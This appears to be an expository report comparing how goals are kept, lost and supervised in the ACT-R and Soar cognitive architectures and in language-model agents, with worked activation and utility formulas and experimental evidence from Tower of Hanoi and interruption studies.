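# Supervisory control in ACT-R, Soar and language-model agents

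## What supervisory control is and how the two kinds of system are built

Supervisory control is the set of processes by which an agent sets and keeps its goals, chooses between competing actions, and steps in when routine behaviour fails or runs into conflict. Psychologists developed the idea to explain human attention. For example, people can walk a short stretch of flat, safe ground while thinking of something else, but they need to take deliberate care on a dangerous stretch. Builders of artificial agents also have to provide this control, and they do so in two quite different kinds of system: cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, and language-model agents.

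ACT-R and Soar are the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures, which are fixed programs that turn rules and memories into behaviour. Language-model agents are newer. In these, ordinary software runs a language model repeatedly, feeding it the results of its own actions, until the task is finished or abandoned. An agent of either kind has to keep its goal across many small steps and can lose it along the way. In ACT-R and Soar, exact published mechanisms govern how a goal is kept or lost. In a language-model agent, this depends partly on software that a programmer can read and partly on a trained network whose workings nobody wrote by hand.

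### A supervisor that can only nudge

The best-known version of the idea is in Norman and Shallice's *Attention to Action* (1980). The unit of their theory is the schema, a stored routine for a well-learned behaviour such as braking or typing a letter. A schema lies dormant until something activates it and gives it an activation value. Several things raise or lower this value. A higher-level schema can activate the schema, as "drive the car" activates steering, stopping and overtaking. Its activation also depends on how well the scene matches its trigger conditions, and other active schemas inhibit it if they need the same hand or the same memory. Once the value passes a threshold, the schema controls action until it reaches its goal, is blocked or is actively switched off, even if its activation falls before then. Norman and Shallice call this competition contention scheduling, and on their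 account it is enough for most of daily life.

Above it they put a supervisory attentional mechanism, which monitors the whole system and can raise or lower the activation of particular schemas but cannot select one. A strong enough trigger can therefore override it, which is how they explain why a person trying to attend to something else still notices some words. They list five kinds of task that need the supervisor: planning and decision-making, troubleshooting, new or ill-learned sequences, dangerous or technically difficult acts, and anything that requires overcoming a strong habit or a temptation. Supervision is slow, and acts that could have run in parallel must run one at a time under it.

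Part of Norman and Shallice's evidence comes from slips. William James described a person who went to the bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed and ready for bed. Norman and Shallice class this as a capture error, in which the intended sequence shares steps with a more frequent one and, without supervision at the branching point, the person follows the frequent one. Other evidence comes from patients with frontal lobe damage. In a card-sorting test, these patients keep sorting by the old rule after the examiner has told them it is wrong, yet clinicians also find them unusually distractible. The loss of a supervisor would produce both of these seemingly contradictory symptoms. When one schema is much stronger than the others, nothing inhibits it, and when several are about equally strong, control keeps switching between them. However, Norman and Shallice fitted this explanation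 to existing clinical reports and did not test a new prediction.

### Executive processes as working programs

Norman and Shallice described only in prose how the supervisor chooses which schema to favour. In *Modern Computational Perspectives on Executive Mental Processes and Cognitive Control*, Kieras, Meyer and colleagues (1999) criticised earlier theorists of a general executive for supplying no explicit algorithm for one. Without an algorithm, the supervisor risks being a homunculus, a little person in the head who does what the theory was meant to explain.

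Their remedy was to write the supervisor as a program in their own architecture, EPIC. Like ACT-R and Soar, EPIC runs on production rules, which are if-then rules. The system tests each rule's conditions against working memory, the information that can directly affect the next step, and the rule's actions change working memory. One rule might be: if the goal is task C and the digit 1 is on the screen, press the key under the right middle finger. An executive process is a further set of rules that adds and deletes items in working memory. One executive rule suspends a task by deleting its goal, so that none of the task's own rules match, and another resumes the task by putting the goal back. Kieras and colleagues took the pattern from computer operating systems, which schedule programs, share out hardware among them and break deadlocks regardless of what the programs are for.

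A supervisor written this way makes numerical predictions, and some of them failed. In an experiment by Erick Lauber, students pressed keys in response to digits, either keeping to one pairing of digits and fingers or alternating between two. Alternating slowed them by 200 to 300 milliseconds. Swapping one goal for another in EPIC takes a single cycle of about 50 milliseconds, which accounts for only part of that delay. Kieras and colleagues added routines that clear the old pairing out of working memory and fetch the new one from long-term memory, at about 150 milliseconds each. They chose those durations to fit the data, so the good fit is weak evidence that people work this way. There is firmer evidence that a goal swap alone is too fast to explain the delay. Most of the delay seems to come from replacing the information that goes with the goal.

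They also modelled an experiment by Martin-Emerson and Wickens, in which participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target while responding to arrows that appeared in a second window. Kieras and colleagues wrote several supervisors for this pair of tasks. A strict one let only one task proceed at a time, a more liberal one let tasks use the eyes and hands on request, and a customised one had rules designed for the needs of these two tasks. When tracking was difficult and the windows were far apart, participants' average tracking error was about 21 pixels. The model's was 43 with the strict supervisor, 30 with the liberal one and 23 with the customised one.

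Kieras and colleagues treat the strict version as a stand-in for Norman and Shallice's supervisor, and conclude that the data count against both. This seems hasty, because Norman and Shallice's theory lets well-practised tasks run side by side, and its supervisor only biases the competition between schemas. But the theory doesn't specify how strongly schemas inhibit one another, so nobody can calculate how many pixels of error it predicts, which was the original complaint.

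The customised supervisor did better, but it would be useless for any other pair of tasks. Kieras and colleagues count this as a limitation of EPIC, which at that point had no successful general executive. They also suspect that with enough practice the supervisor disappears, and the task rules themselves coordinate the use of the eyes and hands. A version built this way responded to the arrows faster than the participants did. Kieras and colleagues take this to mean that the participants, though skilled, could still have improved.

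### The design that ACT-R and Soar share

EPIC, ACT-R and Soar share the idea of an architecture. *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, by Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, describes this as the fixed structure that frames the mind's processing. More precisely, a cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes that store and apply an agent's knowledge, and it is the same for every task. Anything specific to a task, such as playing chess or flying a plane, is part of the knowledge. Learning can add to this knowledge but cannot change the architecture.

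Researchers from both the ACT-R and Soar communities have described the structure the two systems share as the Common Model of Cognition. It has three kinds of memory, plus perception and motor control. Working memory holds the present situation and the agent's goals. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act, in the form of rules. Declarative memory holds facts and experiences, which have no effect on the rules until the agent retrieves them into working memory. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the cycle that connects these parts. Procedural memory tests the contents of working memory and selects one action, which changes working memory and so sets up the next selection. In models of people, a cycle lasts about 50 milliseconds.

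Suppose an agent has the goal of phoning a friend and the number is not in working memory. A rule matches that situation and places a cue in a buffer, an area of working memory that links the rules to another module, in this case declarative memory. The module searches for the best match. If it finds the number, it places the number in the buffer, and a rule for dialling can match. If it finds nothing, it posts the word "failure", and a rule for looking in the address book can match instead. The architecture has no part specific to telephoning and no component that oversees the whole task, because each step makes the next one possible.

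ACT-R's main purpose is to model how people think, including their errors and reaction times, while Soar's is to build capable general agents. Forgetting a goal can therefore make a model of a person more accurate, though it can be a fault in a robot. Each architecture has also been used for the other purpose, but the difference shows in their designs. ACT-R limits working memory to a fixed set of buffers, so its agents have to store intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them later. Soar sets no limit on working memory. Laird observes that this makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to reproduce the ways people manage short-term memory.

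Laird also sorts the information inside these systems by what the rules can do with it, which is important for supervision. Agent data are the ordinary contents of the memories, such as the friend's number or the goal of phoning. Rules can read and change them in working memory. Metadata are numbers and links that the architecture attaches to agent data. Activation reflects how recently and how often the agent has used a memory, and helps determine whether a retrieval succeeds. Utility is a learned estimate of how worthwhile a rule or other unit of action is, and influences which one is selected. Only the architecture can read or update metadata, so Laird speaks of a wall between metadata and agent data. Status data are the short reports that a module posts in its buffer, such as "busy", "success" or "failure". Rules can read these but cannot change them.

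An agent in either architecture therefore cannot check how close it is to forgetting its goal, or how narrowly one action beat another. It can infer or influence such things only indirectly, for example by noticing that a retrieval was slow or by rehearsing a fact to raise its activation. The status reports are its only direct information about how its own machinery is working, and ACT-R posts none about the selection of rules. When Soar cannot select or apply an action, however, it records the reason in working memory. Laird is not sure that rules have to be kept from metadata so strictly. He suggests that they might safely be allowed to read it, as they read status reports, but is more doubtful about letting them write it.

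### Language models and the software around them

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it produces a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Using the model does not normally change it, so any information it should use beyond what it learned in training has to be in the text it receives.

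The context window is the text that a model can take into account in one call. It has a maximum length, and instructions, the user's request, earlier steps and the contents of files must all fit within it.

A tool call is output in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run or a page to fetch. The model only writes the request. Other software carries it out and adds the result to the text given to the model the next time it is called.

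That other software is the scaffold. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably for the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, managing tool calls and returning results. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) adds that the harness maintains state and resumes work, which a model cannot do alone when each call starts afresh. Usage varies, however. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the standing instructions, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop. This report uses "scaffold" for both, because a line in the instructions and a test in the loop can do the same job in controlling the agent.

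### Functions without a supervisor module

Neither ACT-R nor Soar has a component that corresponds to Norman and Shallice's supervisor. Laird writes that in both, complex thought arises from sequences of the basic cycle, with no added module for planning or for metacognition, which is reasoning about one's own thinking. Other architectures, such as MIDCA and Clarion, place special modules on top of ordinary cognition to monitor and modify it. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) prefer a single level, on which an agent reasons about itself with the same rules, memories and cycle that it uses for everything else. It can do so as soon as information about its own processing enters working memory. They accept that such an agent can examine only what it has retrieved from its long-term memories, not the memories as a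 whole.

*A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) would add a module for metacognitive assessment, linked to one for emotion. This module would be closer to a supervisor than anything in the present Common Model. But as Laird and colleagues describe it, it would have a buffer in working memory like any other module, and assessing a situation is different from choosing what to do about it.

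Supervisory control should therefore be identified by the functions a system performs, rather than by looking for a separate supervisor component. This also applies to language-model agents, whose scaffolds may or may not include a component with that name. The systems can have these functions in common, and three questions help identify them.

Agents differ in where they hold a goal and in what ends it. In EPIC, a goal is an item in working memory, and it ends when a rule deletes it. A language-model agent may hold its goal as a sentence in the context window and stop once the model generates a report of success. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript with a statement that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

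Kieras and colleagues let items in EPIC's working memory drop out or become corrupted, so an agent can lose its place in a sequence, as people do. Information is instead lost from a context window when the scaffold leaves text out of a call, and that text then has no effect on the call.

EPIC fires all matching rules at once, so conflicts arise when different actions need the eyes, hands or voice at the same time, and its executive rules have to resolve them. ACT-R fires only one rule at a time, so it has to select a rule on every cycle.

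## How ACT-R selects one rule at a time

ACT-R selects a rule by finding those that match the contents of its buffers and comparing their utilities, a single number for each rule. The choice depends only on what the buffers currently hold and how past experience has shaped the utilities. ACT-R stands for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, trace the architecture back to a 1973 simulation of human memory, and they think it still models memory best. "Rational" refers to a method that its main author, the psychologist John Anderson, adopted around 1990. He assumed that a mental mechanism is close to optimal for its environment, and studied the environment to work out what the mechanism must be.

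### One cycle

ACT-R's modules, which include vision, hand movements, declarative memory and goals, all run at the same time, and each puts its results in a buffer. The rules can test only what is in the buffers. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) compares this limit with the way people are aware of the object they are attending to but not of everything in view. On each 50-millisecond cycle, one matching rule fires and changes the buffers.

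Suppose an agent has to add 64 and 36 and has no stored answer. One buffer records that it is adding and has reached the units column, and another holds the two numbers. A rule matches this pattern and requests the sum of 4 and 6 from declarative memory. The retrieval takes a moment. If no other rule matches in the meantime, ACT-R waits until the buffers change, as *Metacognitive threshold* (2023) explains. When the fact that 4 + 6 = 10 arrives, a second rule matches. It records the 0, carries the 1 and notes that the tens column is next.

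ACT-R agents work step by step because of two limits. Each buffer can hold only one chunk, so an agent can retrieve only one fact, or look at only one object, at a time. Only one rule can fire per cycle, even if several match.

The limit of one rule per cycle is disputed, because people who have practised two tasks can sometimes do both at once with almost no slowdown. Schumacher and colleagues had participants say whether a tone was low, middle or high, and press a key to show where something had appeared on a screen. The two responses took 445 and 279 milliseconds on average when the tasks were done separately, and 456 and 283 when they were done together. Anderson and colleagues reply that a tone takes longer to detect than a position, so in their model the two tasks rarely need to fire a rule at the same moment. When they do, one task waits for at most 50 milliseconds. Hazeltine, Teague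 and Ivry argue against such a bottleneck, but they did find some interference between highly practised tasks, probably 20 to 40 milliseconds. A delay this small is compatible with ACT-R's limit but isn't strong evidence for it.

### The goal and imaginal buffers

A person who sees the numbers 64 and 36 could add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone. In ACT-R, the goal buffer makes the difference. According to Ritter and colleagues, it holds the control state, which in the example is that the agent is adding and has reached a certain column. The imaginal buffer is a scratch pad for the context, such as the two numbers and the digits of the answer so far. A single goal chunk used to hold all of this. The designers split it in ACT-R 5, released in 2001, to keep inessential information out of the goal. (Early versions also kept a stack of unfinished goals, which later ones dropped.)

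The goal module can only create a goal chunk when a rule requests one, change the chunk's contents, or clear the buffer and save the chunk in declarative memory. It has no test for success, so a goal ends only when some rule replaces or clears it. A goal does not fade while it is in the buffer, but after a rule clears it, it becomes an ordinary chunk in declarative memory that the agent may be unable to retrieve.

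Anderson and colleagues were not sure that people have a single goal structure. In a brain-imaging study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs, activity in three separate regions reflected the number of subgoals participants had to set. The goal structure that ACT-R keeps in one module might therefore be spread across several.

### Which memories the agent can retrieve

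Activation determines whether the agent can retrieve a chunk and how long this takes. Its first component, base-level activation, depends on past use:

*B* = ln(*t*₁⁻ᵈ + *t*₂⁻ᵈ + … + *t*ₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the times, in seconds, since each of the *n* occasions when the agent stored or used the chunk, and *d* is the decay rate, normally 0.5. The formula came from rational analysis. Anderson and Schooler studied how often and how recently items had come up, and found that a sum of this form gives the log odds that an item will come up again.

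The second component is spreading activation, which reflects the current context:

*A* = *B* + *W*₁*S*₁ + *W*₂*S*₂ + …

*A* is the chunk's total activation, and each term after *B* represents one item in the current goal. *W*₁ is the first item's share of attention, usually 1 divided by the number of items. *S*₁ is the strength of the association between that item and the chunk. It equals *S* − ln(*f*₁), where *S* is a constant, often about 2, and *f*₁ is the number of chunks associated with the item. An item with many associations is therefore a weak cue for each of them.

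ACT-R adds random noise to activation and retrieves a chunk only if the result is above a threshold. The probability of retrieval, *P*, and the time it takes, *T*, are:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*A* − τ)/*s*))

*T* = *F* × e^(−*A*)

Here, τ is the threshold, *s* sets the amount of noise and is typically about 0.4, and *F* is a scaling factor. Researchers have to estimate τ and *F* for each task, but Anderson and colleagues report that the two tend to vary together, so that a chunk at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds to retrieve.

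For example, suppose an agent used a chunk 100, 25 and 4 seconds ago. Those uses contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so *B* is ln 0.8, or −0.22. With a threshold of −1 and no activation from the context, the chance of retrieving the chunk is 87%. If the agent spends the next 96 seconds on something else, *B* falls to −1.34 and the chance falls to 30%. If one of two items in the goal buffer is then associated with this chunk and two others, the activation rises by 0.45 and the chance rises to 57%. If that item were associated with this chunk alone, the chance would be 84%.

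ACT-R gives intentions no special protection, so the same arithmetic applies to an intention that the agent has put aside. Whether the agent retrieves it depends on how recently the agent thought of it, on whether the current goal contains a good cue, and on chance.

There is good evidence that memory for facts works roughly like this. Pirolli and Anderson had participants practise recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. Participants were slower to recognise a sentence when its person or place appeared in three, and practice reduced this difference without removing it. Anderson and colleagues' predictions had a correlation of .986 with the recognition times. The two parameters they fitted to the data did not affect this correlation, because they only shift and stretch the predicted times.

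A high correlation shows that a model's predictions rise and fall with the data, but it is not a very demanding test. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* that researchers should instead calculate how probable the observed data are under a model. None of the 15 ACT-R journal papers they counted from the previous two years had done so.

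### Which rule fires

The utility of a rule is a running estimate of the reward that follows when it fires. Gianferrara, Betts and Anderson (2021), in *Cognitive & motor skill transfer across speeds*, give the current formula:

*U*ₙ = *U*ₙ₋₁ + α(*R*ₙ − *U*ₙ₋₁)

*U*ₙ is the rule's utility after its *n*th update, and *U*ₙ₋₁ is its utility before that update. The learning rate, α, sets how far each reward moves the estimate. *R*ₙ is the effective reward at that update, which *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) defines as the external reward minus the time between the selection of the rule and the arrival of the reward. When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates all the rules that have fired since the previous reward. Rules that fired earlier get less credit than later ones, but a useless rule gets about as much credit as a useful rule that fired just before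 or after it.

ACT-R then adds noise to the utilities and selects the matching rule with the highest result. The probability that this will be rule 1 is:

*P*₁ = e^(*U*₁/(√2 × *s*)) / (e^(*U*₁/(√2 × *s*)) + e^(*U*₂/(√2 × *s*)) + …)

The denominator has one term for each matching rule. The noise in utilities is *s*, which researchers set separately from the noise in activation. If *s* is 0.5 and two rules match, with utilities of 6 and 5, the first has about an 80% chance of firing.

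Because of the noise, the other rule sometimes fires, and a reward can then raise its utility. If a reward of 10 arrives two seconds after it fires, its effective reward is 10 − 2, or 8. With a learning rate of 0.2, its utility rises from 5 to 5 + 0.2 × (8 − 5), or 5.6. If the first rule still has a utility of 6, the second rule's chance of firing next time rises from 20% to 36%. Another effective reward of 8 would raise its utility to 6.08, just above the first rule's.

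People's choices show a similar randomness. Friedman and colleagues had participants guess which of two buttons would light up, one of which lit up 90% of the time. The best strategy is to choose that button every time, but in tasks like this people often choose an option about as often as it is right. Anderson and colleagues modelled the experiment with one competing rule for each button and one fitted parameter. Their model shifted gradually towards the better button and would have ended up choosing it 86% of the time.

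That model used an older formula, in which utility was *PG* − *C*. *P* was the estimated probability that the rule would lead to the current goal, *G* was the value of that goal, and *C* was the expected cost, usually in time. The newer formula is simpler but omits the value of the current goal. A rule's utility now summarises the rewards it has received, including those from when the agent was pursuing a different goal. The current goal affects selection only by determining which rules match.

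Some ACT-R models use memory instead of utility to make the important choices. In instance-based learning, the agent stores past attempts as chunks and retrieves one that resembles the present case. *Intrinsic motivation in cognitive architecture* cites several studies in which this worked better than utility learning. The agent still needs rules to request the memory and act on it, but the activation of the chunks largely determines which action it chooses.

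### How practice produces new rules

Utility learning can only choose among existing rules. ACT-R also creates new rules through production compilation, which combines two rules that fire one after the other. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with a test in which people learn to answer each word with a number. When "vanilla" appears, the first rule starts a search of declarative memory for the number that goes with the word. The search returns 7, and a second rule types whatever number is in the retrieval buffer. Compilation produces a rule that types 7 when "vanilla" appears, without a retrieval.

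ACT-R cannot combine two rules if the second has to wait for the result of a perception or movement that the first requested. If it could, combining rules that read a word, for example, would put that particular word into the new rule, and the agent would in effect hallucinate the same word every time.

A new rule starts with a utility of zero, so at first it almost never fires when the original pair could fire instead. Each time the original pair fires in sequence, ACT-R creates the same rule again and moves its utility part of the way towards the utility of the first rule in the pair. Suppose that first rule has a utility of 5, and the learning rate and noise are the same as before. The new rule's chance of being selected over it is less than 0.1% at first, about 9% after five repetitions and about 32% after ten.

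Once the new rule starts to fire, it receives its own rewards, and ACT-R subtracts less time from them because the rule skips a step. If the retrieval took 300 milliseconds, the new rule saves 350, including 50 for one cycle. Its utility should settle about 0.35 above its parent's, which gives it a 62% chance of being selected. The advantage is larger if the skipped retrieval is slower or there is less noise.

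This slow start helps prevent a single mistake, such as memory supplying the wrong number for "vanilla", from becoming a habit. It also seems closer to how people learn. Soar normally uses a new rule as soon as it has learned it, but Laird reports that modeling human learning closely required changing Soar so that it had to learn a rule several times before using it.

Anderson and colleagues tested compilation on a much larger task, in which 16 participants learned to identify aircraft on a simulated naval radar screen. The model started with the instructions stored as chunks and general rules for retrieving and following them. Its first attempt to save an identification came 1.738 seconds after the previous keystroke. In that time it retrieved several instructions and tried to retrieve the location of "Save" on the menu. When this retrieval failed after 0.368 seconds, another rule could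 match, and it fetched the instructions for searching the menu. By the end of practice, compiled rules led straight from one key to the next, and the interval had fallen to 0.300 seconds.

The participants sped up in much the same way. Anderson and colleagues fitted only two parameters to the data, which makes the match more impressive than if they had fitted many. However, they assumed that the model could always retrieve its instructions instantly, and they admit that the participants' memory was not quite that good.

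### Control without a controller

The radar model followed instructions, recovered from a failed retrieval, and became faster, all with the basic cycle. Its control was spread across buffer contents, rule conditions, and the numbers attached to rules and chunks.

In this arrangement, the goal is one of the patterns that a rule may test. Most rules in a typical model test it, but a rule that doesn't can fire whenever its conditions match, whatever the agent is trying to do. Anderson and colleagues mention that patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, may respond to the sight of a comb by combing their hair. They link the goal buffer to part of this region and the selection of rules to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. On this account, the patients can still select rules, but without information about the goal. Norman and Shallice explained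 the behaviour of similar patients by the loss of a supervisor, whereas ACT-R can explain it by the loss of only some of the information a supervisor would have used.

Timing can also determine which rule fires. ACT-R compares utilities only among rules that match on the same cycle. If the right action depends on a memory that takes 300 milliseconds to retrieve, any other rule that matches in the meantime will fire first, even if its utility is lower. Compiled rules have an advantage because they do not wait for a retrieval. *Implementation Intention and Reminder Effects on Behavior Change* uses compilation to explain how people form habits, and points out that it can remove the need to set and maintain a sequence of goals. This also leaves fewer chances for a different rule to take over.

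ACT-R can therefore explain how the man who went upstairs to change for dinner ended up ready for bed. The next habitual step matched what was in front of him, but he had to retrieve his reason for going upstairs from declarative memory. We can see how this slip could happen without building an ACT-R model of it, but we would need a model to predict how often it happens.

The lack of central control matters more when an agent has to solve unfamiliar problems. If one rule undoes the work of another, the agent can get stuck in a loop. Each rule still matches the buffers when its turn comes, and no component compares the agent's progress with its plan. There may be no plan unless earlier rules have built one and stored it as chunks. Utility learning does not help until a reward arrives, because only a reward changes the rules' utilities. Chance may break the loop, or the modeller may have written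 a rule to do so. Similarly, Ritter and colleagues note that a model will stop running if it has no strategy for coping with a failed retrieval.

Rules cannot read utilities, so the agent cannot detect such trouble by inspecting the utilities. Rules also often generate the rewards, and Laird points out that a new task may need new reward rules before the agent can learn anything useful from its results.

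Laird writes that "metacognition has been relatively unexplored in ACT-R". The architecture does not rule it out, since an agent can store a record of its own steps and use rules to examine that record. But the modeller has to supply these rules, and the record has to pass through the buffers one chunk at a time. Laird suggests that a system with similarly limited working memory could have an extra buffer to signal when action selection had failed and allow at least one level of reasoning about the failure. He leaves open whether that would be enough for complex thought, and whether people have anything like it.

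## Why ACT-R gave up the goal stack and the executive

ACT-R models once used two special control mechanisms, a goal stack and an executive. The goal stack was a separate memory that kept unfinished goals in order and never lost one. The executive was a set of rules, or later a scheduling mechanism, that controlled which of several tasks could run at a given moment. Researchers replaced the stack with ordinary memory, where goals can be forgotten, and the executive with a few rules for sharing modules. These changes made the models simpler, and removing the stack also let them make some of the mistakes that people make.

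### Pushing and popping goals

In computing, a stack is a list that a program can change only at the top. Pushing adds an item to the top, and popping removes the top item. Altmann and Trafton (1999), in *Memory for Goals*, give the example of a trip to a conference. The traveller pushes the goal of attending the conference, then catching a flight, then taking a shuttle to the airport. At the airport, the traveller pops the shuttle goal, and catching the flight is on top again.

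The Tower of Hanoi seems well suited to a stack. The player has to move a pile of disks from peg A to peg C, one at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. Suppose there are four disks, numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 4. Before disk 4 can go to C, disk 3 has to go to B. That requires disk 2 to go to C, which requires disk 1 to go to B. A model with a stack pushes "4 to C", "3 to B" and "2 to C", then moves disk 1 to B. It then carries out the top goal, "2 to C", and pops it, which uncovers "3 to B". Disk 1 is on B, so the model pushes "1 to C" and continues.

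ACT-R 4 (Anderson and Lebiere, 1998) had a built-in goal stack. When a model popped a goal, it could retrieve the one below instantly and without error, however long that goal had waited. People solving the Tower of Hanoi set aside a goal such as "move disk 3 to peg B" for five to ten seconds while they think about other disks. If that goal were stored as an ordinary chunk, it would lose activation in that time, and the player might confuse it with another goal.

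*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) traces the goal stack to a reasonable simplification. Early researchers wanted to explain the order in which people take the steps of a problem, so they assumed that old goals would be available when needed and put off explaining how people remember them. Other psychologists then treated this assumption as a finding. Some argued, for example, that the mind must actively suppress finished intentions, because ACT theory gave goals such strong and lasting activation. Anderson and Lebiere themselves had admitted to "not being particularly sanguine" about perfect memory for goals.

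Some everyday evidence already counted against the goal stack. People often take their copies from a photocopier and leave the original behind. With a stack, making copies would be the first goal pushed and the last one popped, so no step would be left to forget. People doing arithmetic also work through subgoals in varied orders, whereas a stack always returns the newest one first.

### The cost of returning to a goal

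Anderson and Douglass (2001) timed people on 15-move Tower of Hanoi problems to measure how much storing and retrieving goals slowed them down. According to Hodgetts and Jones, in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, storing a subgoal explained very little of the variation in the times. Participants did slow down when they had to retrieve one. The longer ago they had formed it, the slower they were and the more likely they were to have forgotten it. Anderson and Douglass concluded that people do not bother to prepare a goal before setting it aside, even at the risk of forgetting it. In their ACT-R model, goals were ordinary chunks that decayed. Each subgoal still contained a pointer to its parent, so the model could forget a goal but never retrieve the wrong one.

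Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interrupting Problem Solving*, tested the stack by interrupting people. Their 15 participants did the Tower of London, a similar puzzle in which all the disks are the same size and the player has to copy a target arrangement. Participants had to plan the whole solution before making a move. In six of the 25 trials, the puzzle disappeared after the third of six moves, and they spent about five seconds choosing which of six statements best described their mood. If a stack had kept their place, the fourth move should have taken no longer than usual. It took 6.97 seconds on average, compared with 4.07 in matched problems without an interruption. Switching between simple tasks typically adds only a few tenths of a second, so the switch alone cannot explain the difference.

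When participants met an equivalent position as the start of a new three-move problem, their first move took 9.04 seconds. Hodgetts and Jones infer that interrupted participants were retrieving their old plan rather than making a new one. But the participants could also have remembered part of the plan and worked out the rest from the disks in front of them, so in a second experiment Hodgetts and Jones hid the disks once participants had finished planning. Interruptions still slowed the next move, and a reasoning problem slowed it more than the mood question did.

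Hodgetts and Jones also conclude that interruptions are more disruptive early in a problem, but this is less certain. First moves were slower than third moves overall, but the test of whether interruptions slowed first moves more than third moves fell short of significance.

Interruptions had no clear effect on accuracy. In the first experiment, participants needed extra moves in 37 of 90 interrupted trials and 35 of 90 uninterrupted ones. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which an interruption can make people retrieve the wrong goal. Hodgetts and Jones suggest that errors may have been too rare to reveal an effect, but 40% of these trials contained an error. Perhaps most of the errors came from poor plans, which would make a small effect of interruption hard to detect.

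### Goals as ordinary memories

Altmann and Trafton's model stores goals as ordinary chunks instead of on ACT-R's stack, so the formula for base-level activation applies to them. Suppose an agent used a goal 1 and 4 seconds ago. With a decay rate of 0.5, the goal's activation is ln(1 + 0.5), or 0.41. If the agent spends the next 96 seconds on something else, those uses are 97 and 100 seconds old, and the activation falls to ln(0.102 + 0.100), or −1.60. With a retrieval threshold of −1 and noise of 0.4, the chance of retrieving the goal falls from 97% to 18%.

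The agent may also retrieve the wrong goal, because it retrieves whichever goal is most active. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest wrong goal the interference level. A goal with activation above this level will usually direct behaviour, although noise sometimes causes the agent to retrieve another one.

A new goal has to rise above the interference level before it can take over, so the agent strengthens it by retrieving it repeatedly, about ten times a second in the simulation. This takes time, and a goal strengthened too much will compete strongly with later goals. In one worked example, where a new goal arises every seven seconds, half a second of strengthening is not enough to keep a goal above the retrieval threshold. Longer strengthening keeps it there but raises the interference level for the goals that follow. Decay helps by gradually reducing interference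 from old goals.

A suspended goal needs activation from a cue to recover, because the agent can't strengthen it without first retrieving it. Suppose the goal at −1.60 is competing with a newer goal at 0.41. In ACT-R's formula for spreading activation, a cue that has all of the agent's attention and no association with any other chunk typically adds about 2. That brings the old goal to 0.40, which gives it roughly an even chance of being retrieved. If the cue shares the agent's attention with one other item, it adds only 1, and the newer goal will usually win.

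This cue must be present both before the agent suspends the goal and when the agent returns to it. The first time is necessary because ACT-R associates a cue with a goal only if the agent attends to the cue while retrieving the goal. Altmann and Trafton think that the disks themselves are the cues in the Tower of Hanoi. A player looks at disk 3 when deciding where it should go, and notices it again when moving disk 2 uncovers it.

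They tested the model on data from an earlier Tower of Hanoi study by Anderson's group. In four-disk problems, participants took 9.7 seconds over the first move, 6.6 over the ninth and 5.4 over the thirteenth, but only two or three seconds over each of the others. The model plans and strengthens a series of goals only before these three slow moves. The later ones are faster because the largest disks are already in place, which leaves fewer goals to strengthen. The model accounted for 99% of the variance in move times on four-disk problems and 95% on five-disk problems. Anderson and Lebiere's stack model did equally well, so the times do not favour either model.

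The errors distinguish the two models. The stack model always finishes in the fewest possible moves, which is 15 for four disks and 31 for five, but participants averaged 19.2 and 53.5. Altmann and Trafton fitted all of their model's settings to the times, then used it to predict the number of moves. It averaged 17.7 and 50.6, both within 10% of the participants' results. The match is less close for extra moves alone. The model made 2.7 on four-disk problems and 19.6 on five-disk problems, while participants made 4.2 and 22.5. But it did reproduce the steep rise in errors with an extra disk, which a model with a perfect stack cannot do.

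Altmann and Trafton also tested how much the model depended on remembering goals by disabling retrieval. The model then had to plan again from the largest misplaced disk whenever its simpler rules of thumb did not supply a move. Its times for four-disk problems stayed reasonably close to the participants', but it now accounted for only 52% of the variance on five-disk problems. The evidence that people retrieve their goals therefore comes mainly from the harder puzzles.

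### Do cues help people resume?

This model requires a cue, unlike Anderson and Douglass's, in which preparation makes no difference. Hodgetts and Jones compared the two models using more Tower of London problems. Participants took longer to resume when the mood question covered the whole screen than when it filled one corner and left the puzzle in view. Those who could still see the puzzle might have kept thinking about it while answering, so Hodgetts and Jones added a condition in which the puzzle froze for two seconds before the question covered it. Participants then resumed about as quickly as in the corner condition.

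Two seconds' notice was therefore enough to help, which counts against Anderson and Douglass. This result is weaker evidence for cues, because participants could have spent the two seconds rehearsing their next move. In a later experiment, Hodgetts and Jones changed the colours of the disks during the interruption, and participants found it harder to resume. Altmann and Trafton's model predicts this, but anyone who had planned to move the red disk would probably need time to work out which disk that now was.

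Other experiments are less encouraging. Altmann and Trafton later gave people between two and eight seconds' warning of an interruption, with the task either visible or hidden during that time. Seeing the task helped only when the warning lasted eight seconds, and Hodgetts and Jones suspect this was because the people looking at a blank screen for that long got bored. They also cite studies in which encouraging people to rehearse or make notes before an interruption made their performance worse.

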